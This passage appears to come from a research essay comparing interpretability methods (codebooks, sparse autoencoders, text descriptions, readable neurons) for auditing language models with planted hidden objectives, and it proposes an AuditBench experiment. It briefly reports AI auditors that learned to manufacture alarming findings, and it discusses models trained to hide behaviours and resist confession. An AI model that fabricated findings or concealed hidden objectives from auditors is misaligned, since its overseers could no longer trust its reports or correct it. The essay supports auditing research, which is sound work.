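Agents with the text descriptions could do this without access to the model's training data. The descriptions didn't help agents find many more individual habits. They raised success rates for agents that could search all of the model's training data, but gave no benefit when the search covered only the pretraining documents, where agents often found the invented study almost immediately. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any set-up. Their features captured individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but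 not the idea that connected them.

Two of the researchers' choices probably favoured the descriptions. They extended an earlier marking scheme to give credit for evidence from inside the model. They also started the verbaliser as a copy of the audited model, so its mention of the Oxford study may have come from its own training rather than from the activation. Such a mention could still expose the behaviour, but it would be weaker evidence of what the activation contained.

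Descriptions take a lot of compute. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Each description then takes around 500 tokens to write, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A codebook lookup only compares vectors, so codes could cover far more conversations. Even if descriptions explain an activation better, codes might be useful for choosing which activations to describe.

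### Models built around named concepts

Another approach is to name the items in a model's internal vocabulary before training starts. Guide Labs, which develops interpretable models, did this with Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the model, and the results it reports are the company's own claims.

Guide Labs built a list of more than 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents, then trained a program to label over a trillion tokens with them. A concept layer sits between the transformer and the output, so the score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The company reports that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It also reports that the loss in capability doesn't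 grow with scale, and that more of the prediction passes through concepts in larger models.

If these claims hold up, they weaken the objection that readable models must be much less capable. With named concepts, the auditor also doesn't have to guess what code 417 means. However, the layer comes after the rest of the transformer, so it shows which concepts contributed to a word but not how the model arrived at them. The unnamed concepts or the remainder could also encode a hidden loyalty that nobody put on the list. A test with planted behaviours would be a useful addition to the company's evaluations, which cover attribution, steering and benchmark scores.

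### Neurons that may already be readable

Much of the interest in codes and sparse autoencoders comes from the belief that single neurons are too muddled to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this belief rests partly on misread evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation one considers.

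*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Both estimates could be right, because a neuron with a clear function is only one part of a computation.

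Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later tested the idea more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using a model that sends each token to a few of its many specialist blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. A language model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

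In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron added "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks muddled if one considers only its inputs, but it adds the same name in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts together. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

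A record made of readable neurons can still be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Codes might give a shorter record. But neurons are already part of the model, so a codebook has to improve on them by enough to justify its errors and the work of fitting it.

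Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its goals. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable parts, but now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which may make it harder to catch bad behaviour from text alone. If that trend continues, text-only tools may lose the lead they had in AuditBench. Rebuilding a model around codebooks to get a complete description of it fits these priorities less well, but a low-overhead log that flags suspicious activations would suit them.

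### Where codes are strong and weak

Codes look most promising for causal tests, at least when they are built into a model, as in the state machine. With a fitted codebook, an auditor can still move the activation toward another code, but the result mixes the code's effect with the effects of whatever the codebook left out.

The evidence that codes are readable covers topics, word types and review sentiment, but doesn't yet include a code for deception or hidden loyalty. Fitted codes take little compute and leave the model's abilities intact, whereas codebooks at every layer made the larger language model noticeably worse. Training a model against a reading method can make that method less trustworthy, whatever the format of the record.

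Incompleteness is a serious weakness of fitted codes, because what they leave out may be what an audit needs to find. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) shows this with a different kind of dictionary. It describes each activation using features shared with a set of reference models, then examines the remainder. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert brand. They trained sparse autoencoders on the remainders and found features that were 5 to 22 times as active when the objective appeared. Suppressing these features eliminated the planted behaviour.

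The shared dictionary had left out enough of each objective that the researchers could use the remainder to reveal and control it. A codebook trained on ordinary text could leave out that much too. An auditor could look for what it missed in the quantisation errors, either by keeping the error beside each code or by fitting a second codebook to the errors. But the researchers knew which prompts brought out each objective, and a real auditor often wouldn't.

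### Meanings spread across several codes

An auditor can miss a behaviour in the log even if every label in the codebook is correct. Suppose one code means the user has made a factual mistake and another means the reply agrees with the user. Either can appear in an honest conversation, but together they suggest that the model defers to users who are wrong. An auditor who thinks of this combination can search for it. A pair would be much harder to find if its meaning had nothing to do with either label, for example if code 1 meant happiness beside code 2 but cars beside code 3.

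A codebook of C codes contains C(C − 1)/2 pairs, and the number of larger sets grows much faster. The table uses a codebook of 10,000 codes with eight active at a time, the settings that Tamkin and colleagues used for their language models.

| Codes in the set | Possible sets | Sets present at one token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 8 |
| 2 | 49,995,000 | 28 |
| 3 | About 167 billion | 56 |
| 4 | About 416 trillion | 70 |

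A million tokens would contain 28 million appearances of pairs. If all pairs were equally common, most would appear once or never, too rarely for anyone to label them. Real pairs vary much more in frequency, so an auditor could learn the common ones but might still miss a pair that marks a rare behaviour. These figures are for one codebook. The 410-million-parameter model had 384 codebooks, with 3,072 codes active at each token. That makes 4.7 million pairs at each token, before counting pairs with codes at other positions.

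To test whether two codes work together, an auditor can run the model with neither code, with each one alone and with both. In an invented example, the model praises a bad essay 5% of the time with neither code, 6% with the first, 7% with the second and 60% with both. The joint effect is what remains after subtracting the separate ones:

60 − 6 − 7 + 5 = 52 percentage points

Running this test on every pair in one codebook would take about 50 million runs for each prompt. A shortlist of 100 codes would have only 4,950 pairs. Shortlisting codes that often appear together when the model misbehaves would be safer than choosing them by testing one at a time, because both codes in the example do almost nothing alone.

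If each activation gets only one code, codes within a codebook can't combine, but each combination of properties then needs its own code. Neurons and sparse autoencoder features also express meanings in combination, so this problem isn't unique to codes. Text descriptions have an advantage here because a sentence can state how two facts are related, though it may be false.

### Codes that change when training is repeated

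Retraining a codebook from a different random start can produce codes that fit equally well but have different meanings. Suppose a model's activations fall into four equal groups, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the first number shows whether a reply is flattering and the second whether it is formal. Codes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) separate the replies by flattery, while codes at (0, 1) and (0, −1) separate them by formality. Both pairs have an average squared error of 1, so training could produce either. An auditor might therefore have a code for flattery after one run but not after the next.

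Real activations seldom produce an exact tie, but a codebook with few codes loses many distinctions, and small differences in training could determine which ones. Garg and colleagues note that the starting codebook affects the stability of training and the quality of the concepts. No one appears to have measured how many of a language model's codes reappear after retraining.

The measurement would be fairly simple. Code numbers are arbitrary, so the auditor first has to match codes by the tokens they mark. Suppose code 417 marks 1,000 tokens in one run, code 88 marks 2,000 in another, and 800 tokens are marked by both. Code 88 covers 80% of code 417's tokens, but the shared tokens are only 36% of the 2,200 that either code marks. If code 417 meant flattery, code 88 might cover both flattery and ordinary politeness, so copying code 417's label to code 88 would be a mistake.

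Very common codes can overlap by chance. Two unrelated codes that each mark half of all tokens would share about a third of the tokens that either one marks. The auditor should therefore compare the real overlap with the overlap after shuffling the second run's codes among the tokens.

An auditor could train ten versions of a fitted codebook, since each may take only minutes, and label only the codes that recur across versions. Codes for rare behaviours might be the least likely to recur, because they depend on few examples. Repeating this with a built-in codebook means fine-tuning the whole network each time, which could change the network's behaviour as well as its codes.

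If the model is updated and the auditor keeps the old codebook, new logs remain comparable with old ones, but a new behaviour may fall into the remainder that the codes don't explain. A new codebook might capture the behaviour, but its logs wouldn't be comparable with earlier ones. Using both would be sensible as long as codebooks still take little compute to train. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their text system carries over well to fine-tuned versions of a model, although they didn't study this carefully.

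### An experiment that could count against codes

A fair test could use the AuditBench model trained on invented documents to oppose AI regulation. In the Llama version, an auditor using chat alone found the behaviour in one run of 16, and an auditor using the best tools found it in 15, so a new tool would have plenty of room to improve on chat. Sheshadri and colleagues also made smaller versions from Qwen 3 14B, which would take less compute to study. A pilot would need to confirm that chat alone seldom reveals the behaviour in those versions too.

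Researchers would fit a codebook, a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder to the same layer. Each method would get 600 hours on one H100 chip, slightly more than the reinforcement-learning stage took for the 27-billion-parameter model. The 600 hours would include choosing settings, which the researchers should do on a different AuditBench model. The codebook and sparse autoencoder would probably need less time, and researchers could use the remainder for better labels and repeated training.

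All three should be trained on general text that excludes the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained without them. In the proposed experiment, every agent would get 25,000 tokens for its investigation and the same limit on how much text its tool could return.

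| The agent can chat with the target and sees | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | How far chat alone gets |
| Labelled codes | Whether codes help |
| Labelled sparse-autoencoder features | Whether codes beat the usual dictionary |
| Text descriptions | Whether codes beat ordinary words |
| Codes with their labels shuffled | Whether the labels help even when they are wrong |
| Codes from a randomly initialised copy | Whether the codes only repeat the words in the conversation |

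Shuffling the labels serves the same purpose as replacing EEG with noise. An agent that sees "AI regulation" anywhere in a list of labels may decide to ask about it, even if the label belongs to another code. Swapping labels only between equally common codes would keep the list of labels and the pattern of the log the same, but the labels would no longer match what the codes mean.

For the other control, researchers would run the same conversations through a network with the same design but untrained weights, then fit and label a codebook for it in the same way. Its activations still contain the vectors for each word, so some codes could look meaningful although the network has learned nothing. If agents did as well with these codes as with the real ones, the real codes would probably add little to what was already in the text.

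The agents should also investigate a model without a planted behaviour, and the researchers should count false accusations. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors and found that some learned to manufacture alarming findings. They had to include harmless targets in the training to keep false accusations low.

With 200 runs for each row of the table, the researchers could measure the difference between two success rates to within about 10 percentage points. They could train five codebooks from different random starts, give each one 40 runs and report each codebook's results separately, since a good average might come from one lucky codebook. They should also swap the codes that agents cite as evidence and check whether this changes the target's opposition to regulation more than swapping other, equally common codes does.

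Before starting, the researchers should state which result would count against codes. They could reasonably set the smallest useful gain at 15 percentage points over shuffled labels. If the 95% confidence interval for the codes' gain lay entirely below 15 points, while sparse autoencoders or text descriptions beat chat alone by at least 15 points, codes would have failed on a target where another method worked. If no method beat chat alone, the experiment would provide little evidence about codes in particular.

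A good result for codes would justify trying them on harder targets. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces easier to find than those of a behaviour that developed more gradually. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* supports this by finding that the changes from fine-tuning were concentrated in a small part of the difference between a model's old and new weights. The next target could be an AuditBench model trained on example chats, with the stronger training against confession. On models trained this way, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone.
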